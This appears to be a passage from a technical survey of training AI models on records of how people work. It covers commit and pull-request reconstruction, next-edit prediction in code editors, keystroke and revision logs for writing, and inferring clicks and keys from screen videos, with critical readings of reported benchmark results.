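Each example starts with the files the programmer ended up changing, shown as they were before the first commit, under the heading "Relevant Files Found". The researchers identified these files by comparing the code before and after the pull request. The language model Qwen3-235B wrote the summary and reworded the commit messages.

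If the averaging function had been processed this way, the example might contain a bug report about empty lists, the old file, a fluent explanation of the problem and the two-line guard. It would not include the failed test or the `None`. *daVinci-Dev* notes that a commit history doesn't show how the developer found the right files or how test results shaped the revisions. The paper's reconstruction gives the model a plausible workflow with the same outcome, but doesn't recover this missing information.

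The agent trajectories, which do contain real feedback, came from an agent running on another language model, GLM-4.6. The agent tried each programming task up to four times. About 18,500 attempts passed the tests and 55,500 failed.

The researchers used both kinds of data for mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned most of the models on successful agent trajectories, using either a public set of 0.11 billion tokens or their own set of 0.7 billion. The table shows the percentage of tasks the models solved on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from GitHub. "Rebuilt" means the reconstructed pull requests, which total 68.6 billion tokens, including 41.9 billion in the Python part.

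| Mid-training data | Fine-tuning set | 32B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Small | 34.8 | 38.0 |
| All rebuilt | Small | 39.5 | 46.4 |
| None | Large | 53.0 | 56.6 |
| Python rebuilt | Large | 52.9 | 56.5 |
| All rebuilt | Large | 54.1 | 58.2 |
| Python rebuilt + agent trajectories | Large | 53.6 | 57.8 |
| All rebuilt + agent trajectories | Large | 56.1 | 58.5 |
| Agent trajectories | None | 43.7 | 47.1 |
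| Python rebuilt + agent trajectories | None | 49.9 | 54.8 |

The rebuilt pull requests help more when the fine-tuning set that follows them is small. Before the small set, they add 4.7 points for the 32B model and 8.4 for the 72B model. Before the large set, they add only 1.1 points for the 32B model and 1.6 (eight tasks out of 500) for the 72B model, and the Python part alone adds nothing.

The agent trajectories had a much larger effect for their size. Without mid-training, moving from the small fine-tuning set to the large one raised the scores by more than 18 points. The two sets differ in source as well as size, so the gain isn't purely from having more data. But 0.7 billion tokens of an agent's successful work took the models most of the way to the best scores in the table. Also including trajectories in the mid-training data added another 2.0 points to the 32B model's score and 0.3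 to the 72B model's.

The bottom two rows are the strongest evidence for the rebuilt data. Without fine-tuning, models trained on both kinds of data scored 6.2 and 7.7 points higher than models trained on agent trajectories alone. *daVinci-Dev* concludes that the trajectories teach a model how to interact with its tools, while the pull requests supply knowledge and a variety of code changes. That seems a fair reading, but finished artifacts also contain knowledge of code. None of these comparisons includes a model trained on the same pull requests with the steps removed, so they can't show whether the workflow itself helped.

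Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, came close to making the missing comparison. They treated each pull request as a single change from the old code to the new, without the sequence of commits. Training on 2 million of these changes before fine-tuning raised a 32B model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 17.6% to 30.6%. Training on a similar amount of pull request data prepared more conventionally raised it only to 20.4%.

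Part of the difference comes from including the original bug report in the examples and expressing each edit as a passage to find and its replacement. In tests on the Python data, the score with both was 27.8%. It fell to 25.7% without the bug report, and to 24.4% with ordinary diffs, which locate changes by line number. So a clear statement of the problem and a precise description of the finished change help considerably, even without any record of the steps in between. These scores are not comparable with those in *daVinci-Dev*, which used a different base model and let the model work as an agent.

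Zhu and colleagues kept 18.6% of the 16.4 million pull requests they collected. They dropped the ones that no project had accepted, as *daVinci-Dev* also did. This makes sense for teaching a model good changes, but it removes the abandoned attempts that would make a pull request more like a record of how the work was done.

A project's history can also help without any training. In *Learning to Commit* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an agent attempted 24 past changes to a software project, compared each attempt with the change that the project's experts had accepted, and wrote notes on the differences to use on later tasks. In the most successful of four set-ups, the notes raised the overlap between the files the agent changed and the files the experts changed from 61% to 80%, and the agent's changes were less bloated. But there were only seven test tasks, and in one set-up the overlap didn't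 improve. The agent without notes had no other guide to the project, so notes based on the current code might have worked just as well.

### Predicting the next edit

Some code editors now suggest the programmer's next change, which is the most direct commercial use of process imitation. The idea is older than the current models. Zhang, Bajpai and colleagues (2022) collected 335,687 versions of source files from 12 professional developers and searched them for recurring sequences of edits. For example, a developer who adds a property to a class often then adds a matching parameter to the constructor (the code that sets up new objects of that class), and then a line that assigns the parameter to the property. Their system, *Overwatch*, turned such sequences into templates with gaps for the names. When a developer's latest edits matched the beginning of a template, it predicted the rest, and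 78% of its predictions on later data were right.

GitHub first tried to build a similar feature for its Copilot assistant without recordings, by training a model on internal pull requests. According to GitHub, that model tended not to edit unfinished code or the line the user was typing, often suggested nothing, and did worse than an ordinary language model with no special training. GitHub then recorded editing sessions from staff volunteers, and the model trained on those recordings was the first to beat the ordinary models.

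GitHub's explanation is that pull requests leave out the order of edits, abandoned changes and moments when the right action is to do nothing. This is probably the clearest practical case for recording the process, but it comes from a company's brief account that gives no figures. GitHub also selected the recorded data carefully and found that a small amount of high-quality data worked better than a larger, less curated amount, so the improvement can't be attributed to the recording alone.

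*NES* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. The researchers recorded developers' edits in the company's own editor and split the recordings into steps. At each step, the input is the current code and the recent edits, and the target is what the developer did next. One model predicts where the next edit will be, and another predicts what it will be.

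Developers often finish one task and start an unrelated one, so their earlier edits don't help predict the next. Chen and colleagues used a language model to look for these breaks and replaced the real next edit with an instruction to suggest nothing. The model trained on this data learns to make no suggestion at those points instead of imitating the developer.

Before this training, a small model with 4 billion parameters found the right place for the next edit in 6.6% of cases where it should have suggested a move, and correctly suggested no move in 1.9% of the others. Afterwards, the figures were 72.6% and 89.4%. Claude 4, a much larger general model without the training, scored 67.0% and 9.6%, so the small model's main advantage from learning on the recordings was in recognizing when not to suggest a move. A further round of reinforcement learning raised the first figure to 75.6% but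 lowered the second to 81.6%, because the model became more likely to suggest a move.

The model made little use of long histories. With only the last edit as context, it found the right place to edit 73.2% of the time. It did about as well with the last three edits, but accuracy dropped to between 67% and 68% with five or more. For predicting the content of the edit, three previous edits worked better than one, but longer histories were again worse. The model seems to have mostly learned how one edit leads to the next. Learning a plan that unfolds over an afternoon would take a much longer context, and at least for a model of this size, the extra edits were mostly noise.

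Models can also learn more from commits than GitHub's experience suggests. In *Diff Diffusion*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a system for ByteDance that can change several places in a file at once. They trained it first on open-source commits and then on data that included recent edits. When an edit was needed, it made the right one 41.8% of the time after the first stage and 49.2% after the second. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 122 cases, in which the improvement would be nine more correct edits. The share of cases in which it correctly did nothing stayed at 89.2%. In use, programmers accepted its suggestions about as often as those of ByteDance's earlier model, and it responded faster.

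Standard editor tools can find many of a programmer's next edits without any knowledge of how people work. *Learning Project-wise Subsequent Code Edits* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined 38,000 commits and found that 53.6% contained at least one group of related edits that such tools could detect, such as renaming a variable everywhere it appears. The paper's system uses these tools where it can and a learned model for the rest. In a simulation of real editing sessions, 27.7% of its suggestions were acceptable, slightly more than for the commercial editor Cursor.

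Acceptance rates like this one are the usual measure of success, but they are hard to compare. Chen and colleagues report rates of 43.4% for edits and 51.6% for locations among more than 20,000 developers at Ant Group. The actual rates were about 24% and 28%. Chen and colleagues multiplied them by 1.84, the average number of lines in an accepted suggestion, to make them comparable with tools that suggest more at once. Google's developers accepted 45% of suggestions from *Smart Paste* (2025), but that tool only adjusts code that someone has just pasted, when it is fairly obvious that something needs to change.

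A developer can also raise the acceptance rate by having the model make fewer suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor does this with reinforcement learning. In a simplified version of their method, the model receives a reward of 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when it suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is

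$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. Different rewards would move this threshold. Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. GitHub's November 2025 update led to 24.5% fewer suggestions and a 26.5% higher acceptance rate. The higher acceptance rates may also be partly due to the models becoming more accurate, but these figures don't show how much.

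Cursor's method also moves away from imitation. The model has to predict what the programmer will accept, rather than what the programmer would have typed, and people sometimes accept suggestions they shouldn't. Liu and colleagues had 24 people try three editing tools and found that participants trusted wrong suggestions too readily, whatever their experience.

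## Learning to write from keystroke logs and revisions

Code is convenient to study because researchers can run it to see whether it works. Prose has no equivalent test, so researchers who train models on the writing process have to compare the output with what the writer did, or ask readers to judge it. A keystroke log records insertions, deletions, pauses and jumps between passages, and researchers can divide it into steps of very different sizes.

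### One sentence in three units

Suppose a researcher types "The results show that", stops for 12 seconds, and continues with "sleep helps memory." After writing another paragraph, the researcher goes back and replaces "show" with "suggest". The finished paper contains only the revised sentence. Training data drawn from this work could take any of three forms.

| Unit | The sentence as training data | Steps |
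|---|---|---|
| Character | `T`, `h`, `e` and so on to the full stop; a jump back; four deletions; `s`, `u`, `g`, `g`, `e`, `s`, `t` | 53 |
| Burst of typing | "The results show that"; "sleep helps memory."; a jump back to change "show" to "suggest" | 3 |
| Before-and-after text | Before: "The results show that sleep helps memory." After: "The results suggest that sleep helps memory." | 1 |

As with code, single keystrokes reveal too little about what the person is doing. Koo, Martin-Boyle and colleagues (2023) therefore grouped characters into larger edits in *Decoding the End-to-end Writing Trajectory in Scholarly Manuscripts*. Their browser extension saves the text whenever the writer types a space, starts a new line, pastes something or switches files, then identifies what changed. The essay-writing tool in *Can You See Me Think?* (2025) saves the text when the writer presses backspace,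 so it would keep the version with "show".

Before-and-after pairs are the easiest to train on, but here they leave out the 12-second pause. They can also misrepresent what the writer did. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026) notes that the standard methods for comparing two versions often fail to recognise text that the writer has moved.

Pauses carry some information about what a writer is doing. In *AToM CoWriter* (Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues, 2026), 16 engineers wrote short stories and reported what they were doing whenever they got stuck. The median pause before a report was 76 seconds for setting goals, 27 seconds for generating ideas and 12 seconds for evaluating the text. But a log doesn't show whether a writer who paused was thinking or away from the keyboard. When Edwards and colleagues gave language models timed records of students' programming, a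 model might mistake a break of several days for days of hard thinking, so they removed the times. Typing rhythms can also identify the writer, which is another reason to leave out the times.

### PEER and Wikipedia's edit histories

Much of the public data on revision is before-and-after pairs from Wikipedia, which keeps every saved version of an article, often with the editor's comment. In *PEER*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2022) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to imitate the writing process, using about five million of these edits.

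PEER stands for "plan, edit, explain, repeat". The model reads a passage and up to three reference documents, writes a short plan such as "add more information", and then writes the new version of the passage. A second model can explain the change before the cycle starts again. Training the main model maximises

$$\log p(\text{plan}, \text{new text} \mid \text{old text}, \text{documents}).$$

Wikipedia doesn't record plans, so Schick and colleagues used the editor's comment as both the plan and the explanation. Many edits have no comment or an unhelpful one, and edit histories are hard to get for most other text. To fill these gaps, they trained three more models:

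- **PEER-Undo** guesses what a text looked like before its latest edit. Repeating this turns a finished text into a synthetic process.
- **PEER-Explain** writes several possible comments for an edit. The researchers kept the one that made the real edit most probable, an early form of synthesised reasoning.
- **PEER-Document** invents a source that could have supported the edit.

After training on the invented edits, the model reproduced more of an editor's exact changes when it had the editor's comment as its plan. Its score rose from 21.3 to 23.3 on news articles and from 6.8 to 11.6 on forum questions about politics.

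Schick and colleagues also compared their approach directly with output imitation. They trained a second model, WikiLM, on the same data to write the new text from the title and the documents, without seeing the old text. Both models then wrote introductions for 400 Wikipedia articles. The first score below measures how many words the output shares with the real introduction, and the second is an automatic estimate of how faithful the output is to the documents.

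| Model | Word overlap (ROUGE-1) | Faithfulness (QuestEval) |
|---|---|---|
| WikiLM | 38.4 | 38.7 |
| PEER with its own plans | 37.7 | 40.6 |
| PEER with human-written plans | 39.4 | 41.1 |
| PEER with both | 39.5 | 41.0 |

When PEER wrote its own plans, its introductions were slightly less like the real ones than WikiLM's but more faithful to the documents. With human-written plans, it did better on both measures. These plans were the same for every article ("Create page", then "Add more information" twice), so they contained no information about the subject.

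The differences are small, and PEER's gain in faithfulness might come from rereading the documents, since it had several passes over them and WikiLM had one. Schick and colleagues suggest that WikiLM had more practice at composing text. If an edit replaces one word, PEER learns only the replacement, while WikiLM learns to write the whole passage. A model that imitates the writing process can therefore learn less about writing from scratch than one that learns to write whole passages, even when both train on the same edits.

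PEER also learned from single edits, not from how a whole piece of work develops. Its input included the current text but not the earlier changes, and successive edits to an article often come from different people. The researchers removed edits that someone later reverted, so the training data, like the pull request datasets, lacks many abandoned attempts. Lan and colleagues note that research on revision still often treats each edit in isolation.

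### ScholaWrite: four months of keystrokes

In *SCHOLAWRITE*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded ten computer science graduate students for four months to follow their writing from first draft to finished paper. The students were writing five research papers in Overleaf, an online editor for the typesetting language LaTeX. Each time a student released a key, a browser extension captured the text visible in the editor, compared it with the previous capture and stored the difference.

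The result is 61,504 entries, each with the text before and after a change. The students added about 119,000 words and deleted about 63,000, so a large part of what they wrote is missing from the finished papers. The record leaves out notes and drafts that the students wrote elsewhere, and for four of the five papers it covers only one of the three or four authors.

Two of the researchers then labelled the entries with 15 intentions, which they grouped into planning, implementation and revision. They looked through consecutive changes, decided where each intention began and ended, and gave every entry between those points the same label. "Text production" accounts for 57.4% of entries, "clarity" for 11.5% and "idea organization" for only 0.5%.

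**Predicting the next intention.** In the first experiment, models read the text before a change and predicted its label. The table shows weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes missed labels and false alarms and gives common labels more weight.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| RoBERTa | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.12 | 0.13 |
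| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 0.08 | – |
| GPT-5 | 0.41 | – |

BERT and RoBERTa are small, older models that people often use for classification. Llama barely improved, possibly because it was trained for only one pass through the data, compared with ten for BERT and RoBERTa.

The table lacks a simple baseline. If the test data had the same mix of labels as the full dataset, a program that labelled every entry "text production" would score about 0.42, slightly more than GPT-5. The fine-tuned BERT scores higher, but its score probably overstates what it learned. Le and colleagues assigned entries to the training and test sets at random, so one change to a paragraph could be in the training set and the next in the test set. Since neighbouring entries usually share a label, BERT could do well by recognising the paragraph. Holding out one of the five papers would have better tested whether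 it can predict what a new writer will do.

**Predicting the next change.** A second Llama model learned to write the text after a change, marking the words to keep, delete and add. Fine-tuning raised the similarity between its output and the real text, based on how many characters differ, from 0.64 to 0.98 out of 1. But most changes affect only a word or two in a screenful of text, so a program that copied its input would also score close to 1. The untuned model probably scored lower because it rewrote too much. The result shows that the fine-tuned model learned to leave most of the text alone, but not that it made the right changes.

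In the last experiment, the models worked without a person for 100 rounds, starting from the abstract of a published paper. In each round, one model chose an intention and another revised the text to match. Le and colleagues did this with four abstracts, using either fine-tuned or untuned versions of Llama for both jobs.

Fine-tuning improved the models' results on the automatic measures. The fine-tuned models used a wider range of words and an average of 9.75 of the 15 intentions, compared with 6.75 for the untuned models. They also switched between planning, implementation and revision, as the students had. Le and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made the models' writing process more like a person's.

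Three graduate students, however, judged the results without knowing which model was which, and for all four abstracts every judge found the untuned models' final text more grammatical and logical and their writing process more human-like. The judges also counted an average of 38.4 out of 100 revisions that matched the chosen intention for the untuned models, compared with 16.2 for the fine-tuned ones. In one case, a fine-tuned model that was supposed to generate ideas deleted the abstract instead.

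The frequent switching is weak evidence that the model had learned how people write, because erratic guesses would also produce it. The model that chose the intentions scored only 0.13 at predicting them. Le and colleagues think the training format is partly to blame, since it presents each change separately from the ones around it.

This was one small model, trained once on the work of ten people, so the failure doesn't show that keystrokes are useless for training. The successes are also inconclusive, because the study didn't train a model on the finished papers alone, which would have allowed a comparison with output imitation.

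### What an intention label records

Another problem, which more data would not solve, is that the labels record an annotator's interpretation of a change and not the writer's reason for making it. An annotator might file the change from "show" to "suggest" under clarity, linguistic style or scientific accuracy, when the researcher may have made it only because a co-author insisted. A model that predicts the labels well has learned to agree with the annotators.

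The two ScholaWrite annotators agreed with a weighted F1 of 0.71 on a sample of 1,000 entries. In the earlier pilot by Koo and colleagues, which had four writers, agreement on three doubly labelled samples was 97%, 98% and 1%. The writer of the third sample had typed clean paragraphs from start to finish, which one annotator labelled as planning and the other as implementation. Koo and colleagues concluded that annotators sometimes need to see what happens to the text later, such as whether the writer goes on to expand each paragraph, which would show that the first version was a plan.

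The ScholaWrite annotators could look ahead at later edits when they chose a label, but the models had to predict it from the text before the change. A model that helps someone write can't look ahead either, and in some cases the writer may not have decided what to do next.

Yoshida and colleagues asked the writers themselves, rather than annotators, to report which of six processes they were engaged in, such as generating ideas or revising. The 16 participants made 152 reports. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no special training for the task, matched 54% of the reports when given the text and a summary of the keystroke log, and 47% when given only the text. A small model trained only on the logs matched 45%.

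The log seems to help, but the difference between 47% and 54% is only about 11 reports. Claude's instructions also described typical behaviour in each process, and the researchers had drawn those descriptions from the same 152 reports, which makes the test easier. Self-reporting can also disrupt the writing. A sound reminded participants to report after ten seconds without typing, and one participant said it sometimes made them lose their train of thought.

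### The order in which people type

Another way to use keystrokes is to imitate the order of typing and ignore intentions. In *Reviser*, Diab (2026) built a small language model that writes with a cursor. At each step it inserts a token, deletes the one before the cursor, moves the cursor, or stops. Diab trained copies of the model to write the same web texts in different orders. One artificial order had many cursor jumps, and two others followed patterns from people's keystroke logs.

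The models trained on human-like orders moved the cursor only one to three times per 100 tokens, compared with about 20 for the model trained on the artificial order. Two AI judges compared each model's writing with that of the artificial-order model. Preference scores were 78% to 80% for the human-like orders and 74% to 76% for plain left-to-right writing. The margin of error was about 7 points, so the human-like orders had no clear advantage over writing from left to right.

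That result concerns only cursor movement. The texts came from the web, with no record of what their writers had deleted, so the training data contained no real corrections. To teach the model to delete, Diab inserted wrong words into the data and trained the model to remove them immediately. The model learned to delete 85% to 87% of the words it had just repeated, but it deleted only 5% of plausible wrong words, about the same rate as for correct ones. Changing "show" to "suggest" is like correcting a plausible wrong word, because "show" also fits the sentence. Recorded revisions contain real examples of such changes, and Diab lists real edit histories as a next step.

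## Learning from screen recordings whose clicks and keys must be inferred

A keystroke log exists only if someone set up a recorder before the work began. Videos of people using computers are far more common, because people have been uploading software tutorials, coding livestreams and recorded games for two decades. But a video shows only the screen, and behaviour cloning also needs the clicks and keys.

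Finished artifacts can't fill this gap. A model can learn a good deal about writing programs from a finished program, but a finished spreadsheet doesn't record the menus and buttons someone used to make it. Paying people to record their inputs works, but it is slow. *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that labeling the 22,000 tasks in AgentNet, an open dataset of computer use, took six months and more than $32,000.

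Developers get around this by inferring the inputs, in three stages:

1. Record some people's screens together with their keys and mouse, and train an inverse dynamics model (the labeller) to infer the inputs from the images.
2. Have the labeller add inputs to a much larger collection of videos.
3. Train a policy on the labelled videos by behaviour cloning.

The images in this data are a process record, but the actions, which a model inferred afterwards, are a reconstructed process.

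### Why the labeller can look ahead and the policy can't

Suppose a programmer copies the two-line guard from the averaging function into another file.

| Time | On the screen | Input | When a viewer can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:10 | Two lines become highlighted | Mouse drag | At once |
| 0:12 | Nothing changes | Cmd+C (copy) | At 0:20 |
| 0:16 | Another file opens | Click | At once |
| 0:20 | The two lines appear in that file | Cmd+V (paste) | At once |

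The two lines appear in a single frame, too fast for typing, so the programmer must have pasted them and must have copied them earlier. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* gives the copy command as an example of why a labeller has to see later frames. If $o_t$ is the image at step $t$, $a_t$ is the input and $T$ is the last step, the labeller and the policy estimate

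$$p_{\text{label}}(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_T) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \pi(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t).$$

The only difference is where the images stop. The policy can't use later images because they don't exist yet when it is doing a task. If it had them in training, it would learn to infer each action from its result, which wouldn't help it decide what to do next.

At 0:12, the policy has an image of two highlighted lines. The programmer could be about to copy them, delete them or comment them out, so predicting Cmd+C requires inferring something about what the programmer is trying to do. The labeller mostly has to learn how computers respond to inputs, which is much easier, so a small labelled set can be enough for the labeller but not for the policy.

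Later frames don't always reveal what the input was. If the programmer copies the lines and never pastes them, no later frame shows evidence of the copy. Different inputs can also have similar results, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. For example, highlighted text disappears in the same way whether someone presses Backspace or Delete.

In the third stage, the policy learns from the inferred actions as if they had been recorded. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026) formally sets out the standard version, in which the labeller stays fixed during this stage, so nothing corrects its mistakes. If a labeller misses most keyboard shortcuts, the policy will learn that people rarely use them.

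### Video PreTraining

The method first worked at scale in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI trained a labeller on 1,962 hours of play by paid contractors, along with a record of their key presses and mouse movements. On recordings held out from training, the labeller predicted key presses with 90.6% accuracy and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movements.

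Baker and colleagues then found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft videos through web searches. They removed segments with overlays, such as a video of the player's face, and segments from other versions of the game, which left about 70,000 hours. The labeller inferred the inputs 20 times per second of video, and a policy with 0.5 billion parameters learned to predict them.

The policy learned to chop down trees, turn the logs into planks and the planks into a crafting table. This takes a skilled player about 50 seconds and 970 actions. But the policy averaged only 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors.

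Training a labeller was still a better use of the contractors' recordings than training a policy on them directly. In tests with smaller models, policies trained on up to 1,000 hours of contractor play made no crafting tables. Policies made them only when trained on more than 5,000 hours of data. The labeller also didn't need all the recordings. In another small test, policies stopped improving once their labeller had trained on about 100 hours, and Baker and colleagues put the cost of the contractor data they needed at about $2,000.

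The researchers then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, a task that usually takes skilled players more than 20. They rewarded the model for each item it obtained on the way to the pickaxe. The result depended heavily on what the model had imitated before this training.

| Starting point | Progress after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| No imitation | Almost no reward; never reliably collected logs |
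| Policy trained on all the videos | Mined iron ore and made furnaces |
| The same policy, trained further on videos of the early game | Made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |

Reinforcement learning can only reward things the model sometimes does. Collecting one log takes about 60 attack actions in a row, and a model that attacked with 50% probability at each step would manage this about once in $2^{60}$ attempts, or a billion billion. Imitation made such sequences common enough to reward. Baker and colleagues also penalised the model for moving too far from the policy it had learned by imitation. Without the penalty, it lost skills before they became useful and never progressed beyond making crafting tables.

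The best model made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20%, compared with 57% and 15% for people with the same goal. People made a diamond pickaxe more often than the model, in 12% of episodes. The model also practised for the equivalent of more than 20 years of play, so it did not learn the task just by watching others.

### From Minecraft to desktop software

Minecraft players mostly use the same few keys, whereas desktop software has thousands of different buttons and much of what happens on the screen is text. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) splits the labelling between two models. One finds each action in a video and classifies it, and the other infers details such as where the person clicked or what they typed. Both learned from recordings with logged inputs.

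The labels were noticeably worse than in Minecraft. On 23 hours of held-out recordings, the first model found 76% of clicks and 80% of scrolls, but only 8% of single-key presses and shortcuts, which often leave little trace on the screen. It found about 70% of the actions in ten new YouTube tutorials. People checked 500 actions and judged the second model's details plausible for 66% of them. Together, these figures suggest that the system correctly recovered a little under half of the actions in a new video.

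Lu and colleagues extracted 1.52 million labelled steps from 39,000 YouTube tutorials. The language model GPT-5 wrote a short rationale for each step. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on this data and then on demonstrations that people had recorded. They trained a second copy of the model only on the demonstrations.

On OSWorld-Verified, a set of 369 tasks in real software on Ubuntu Linux, the copy without video training completed 9.3% of tasks and the copy with it completed 14.1% when each task was limited to 20 steps. With a limit of 50 steps, the copy without video training still completed 9.3%, or about 34 tasks, while the copy with it completed 15.8%, or about 58.

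But the better model also trained on 26 billion tokens from the videos, on top of the 8 billion tokens of demonstrations that both copies saw. Some of its improvement may have come from seeing more software, or from GPT-5's explanations, rather than from the inferred actions. With half of the video data, the score at 50 steps was 13.3%, so more data helped, but this doesn't show which part of the data was responsible. Training on the same images and explanations with the actions removed would be a useful control.

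### How much the labels matter

*Watch and Learn* comes closer to isolating the actions. Song and colleagues trained a labeller without using any person's inputs. They had a program browse live web pages and record about 600,000 of its own actions, along with the screen before and after each one. They then used the labeller on 53,125 tutorials for 69 applications.

For comparison, they labelled the same videos with the method from an earlier project, TongUI, which uses an existing computer-use model, UI-TARS-1.5, to infer what the person did. On a test set of web actions, the new labeller was right on 91.7% of actions and TongUI's method on 72.3%. If mistakes were independent, a sequence of 20 actions would be labelled entirely correctly about 18% of the time with the new labeller and 0.2% of the time with TongUI's method.

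The table gives the percentage of tasks that two 7-billion-parameter models completed after training on each set of labels. WindowsAgentArena is a similar benchmark for Windows.

| Model and benchmark | No video training | TongUI's labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, OSWorld-Verified | 1.9 | 5.4 | 13.0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5, OSWorld-Verified | 27.3 | 23.8 | 31.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5, WindowsAgentArena | 18.1 | 12.9 | 24.0 |

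Since the videos were the same, the amount of video can't explain the difference between the last two columns. UI-TARS did worse after training on the poor labels than with no video training at all. Those labels were its own guesses about what people had done, so it isn't surprising that it didn't improve. Qwen2.5-VL knew little about using computers beforehand and gained something even from the poor labels.

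Song and colleagues also gave larger models a few relevant videos as examples, without training them. For OpenAI's o3, screenshots alone left the score unchanged at 21.8%. Adding the inferred actions raised it to 23.0%, and adding rationales written by another model raised it to 24.3%. Each increase amounts to only four or five tasks, but the actions also helped two other models, and screenshots alone did not.

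The 91.7% figure probably overstates how well the labeller did on the tutorials. The test actions came from the same automatic web browsing as the training data, while many of the videos show desktop programs for design or audio editing. The labeller can also choose only among clicking, releasing the mouse button, scrolling, typing, waiting and moving the mouse. It compares only two consecutive images and has no label for keyboard shortcuts, so it could never identify the copy command.

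### FDM-1

In February 2026, Standard Intelligence, a small company in San Francisco, announced FDM-1, which extends the Minecraft method to general computer use. The company trained its labeller on 40,000 hours of contractors' recordings, about 20 times as many as Baker and colleagues had. It then labelled 11 million hours of screen recordings and trained FDM-1 on an undisclosed portion of them.

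The labeller starts with a video in which every action is blank. It predicts an action for each blank, keeps the predictions with the highest confidence, and repeats with those filled in. In the copying example, it could fill in the mouse drag and the paste first, then use the paste to find the copy. Standard Intelligence found that a more conventional labeller, which did not fill in actions in stages, made many typing errors.

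FDM-1 itself works from video at 30 frames per second, whereas most computer-use models look at occasional screenshots. Video at that rate normally takes too much memory. According to Standard Intelligence, an ordinary vision-language model uses about a million tokens for one minute of it. The company trained a video encoder, a network that compresses each frame before the main model processes it, to fit about 1 hour and 40 minutes into the same number of tokens, or fewer than six tokens per frame. The Minecraft policy could look back only six seconds, which is too short to include the reason someone opened a spreadsheet.

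On a screen 1,920 pixels wide, the mouse can move almost 4,000 different distances left or right between two frames. To keep the number of options manageable for FDM-1, Standard Intelligence splits each movement into horizontal and vertical parts and sorts each part into one of 49 bins. The bins are narrow for small movements and wide for large ones, so the model can be precise near a button and approximate when crossing the screen. At each movement, the model also predicts where the next click will be.

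Standard Intelligence checked the inferred labels by training some models on them and others on the contractors' recordings, then comparing the models on its own tests. The models trained on inferred labels were better at hitting targets with the mouse and operating menus and buttons. They also improved at typing and verbal memory, but more slowly than the models trained on contractor data. The company attributes the slower improvement to errors in the inferred labels.

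That explanation is plausible. The cursor is usually visible, so a labeller can follow it, but a key press can be seen only through its effects. *VideoAgentTrek* also had trouble with keys. The advantage in mouse control is harder to interpret, because the internet videos differ from the contractors' recordings in content and quantity as well as labels. The advantage may come from the videos showing a wider range of software. The company also stopped the runs on contractor data early because that data ran out sooner.

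In the company's demonstrations, FDM-1 makes a gear in Blender, a 3D design program, and finds a bug in a mock banking app. After fine-tuning on less than an hour of driving data, it also steered a real car around a block in San Francisco using arrow keys. These results are impressive for a model that learned to act from video without starting from a language model. But they are selected examples, and the company's tests can't be compared with OSWorld scores. Standard Intelligence says in *A Brief Fundraising Update* that it has raised $75 million, partly to train larger models in the same series.

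### Open labellers

FDM-1's labeller and recordings belong to the company, but other groups have built open versions. p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts* describes a labeller that anyone can download. To build the labeller, the group fine-tuned a general vision-language model on recordings from its *crowd-cast* project, which pair video of Mac screens with input logs. The group's *crowd-code* dataset contains no video.

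The labeller takes ten screenshots covering two seconds and lists the key presses, clicks, scrolls and mouse movements between them. On 44 clips checked by hand, its F1 score was 0.86 out of 1. It almost always got the direction of mouse movements right but was less accurate about the distance. p(doom) warns that the labeller can miss or invent actions that leave no visible trace, and that it may confuse Mac shortcuts with those of other systems. A two-second window is also too short to connect the copy at 0:12 with the paste at 0:20.

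Even so, such a tool makes plain screen recordings more useful. For example, it could add approximate clicks and keystrokes to the research sessions in *AGI-CAST*, though two-second windows would reveal little about the researchers' goals.

A single labeller can also work across different programs. For *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) recorded 335 hours of play across 31 games and trained one labeller on several of them. It outperformed labellers that specialised in one game and also worked on games absent from its training data. This may be partly because it predicts when each input happens, instead of giving an answer for every fixed slice of time, most of which contain no input. Training the labeller cost about $800, and the team used it to label more than 1,000 hours of YouTube videos.

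### General models as labellers

The newest projects often skip the first stage. General models now understand video well enough to infer what the person did, so developers don't need to train a labeller on recorded inputs.

The largest such dataset comes from *Video2GUI* (Xiong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) and contains 12.7 million sequences of actions. The researchers started with the titles and descriptions of 500 million YouTube videos and narrowed these down to 4.16 million tutorials, about 300,000 hours in all. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then processed the videos in segments of up to four minutes, listing each task, the actions and when they happened. To mark the exact place of each action on the screen, the model used sharper images from half a second before the action, the moment itself and half a second after. In a manual check of 200 actions, over 95% had accurate details.

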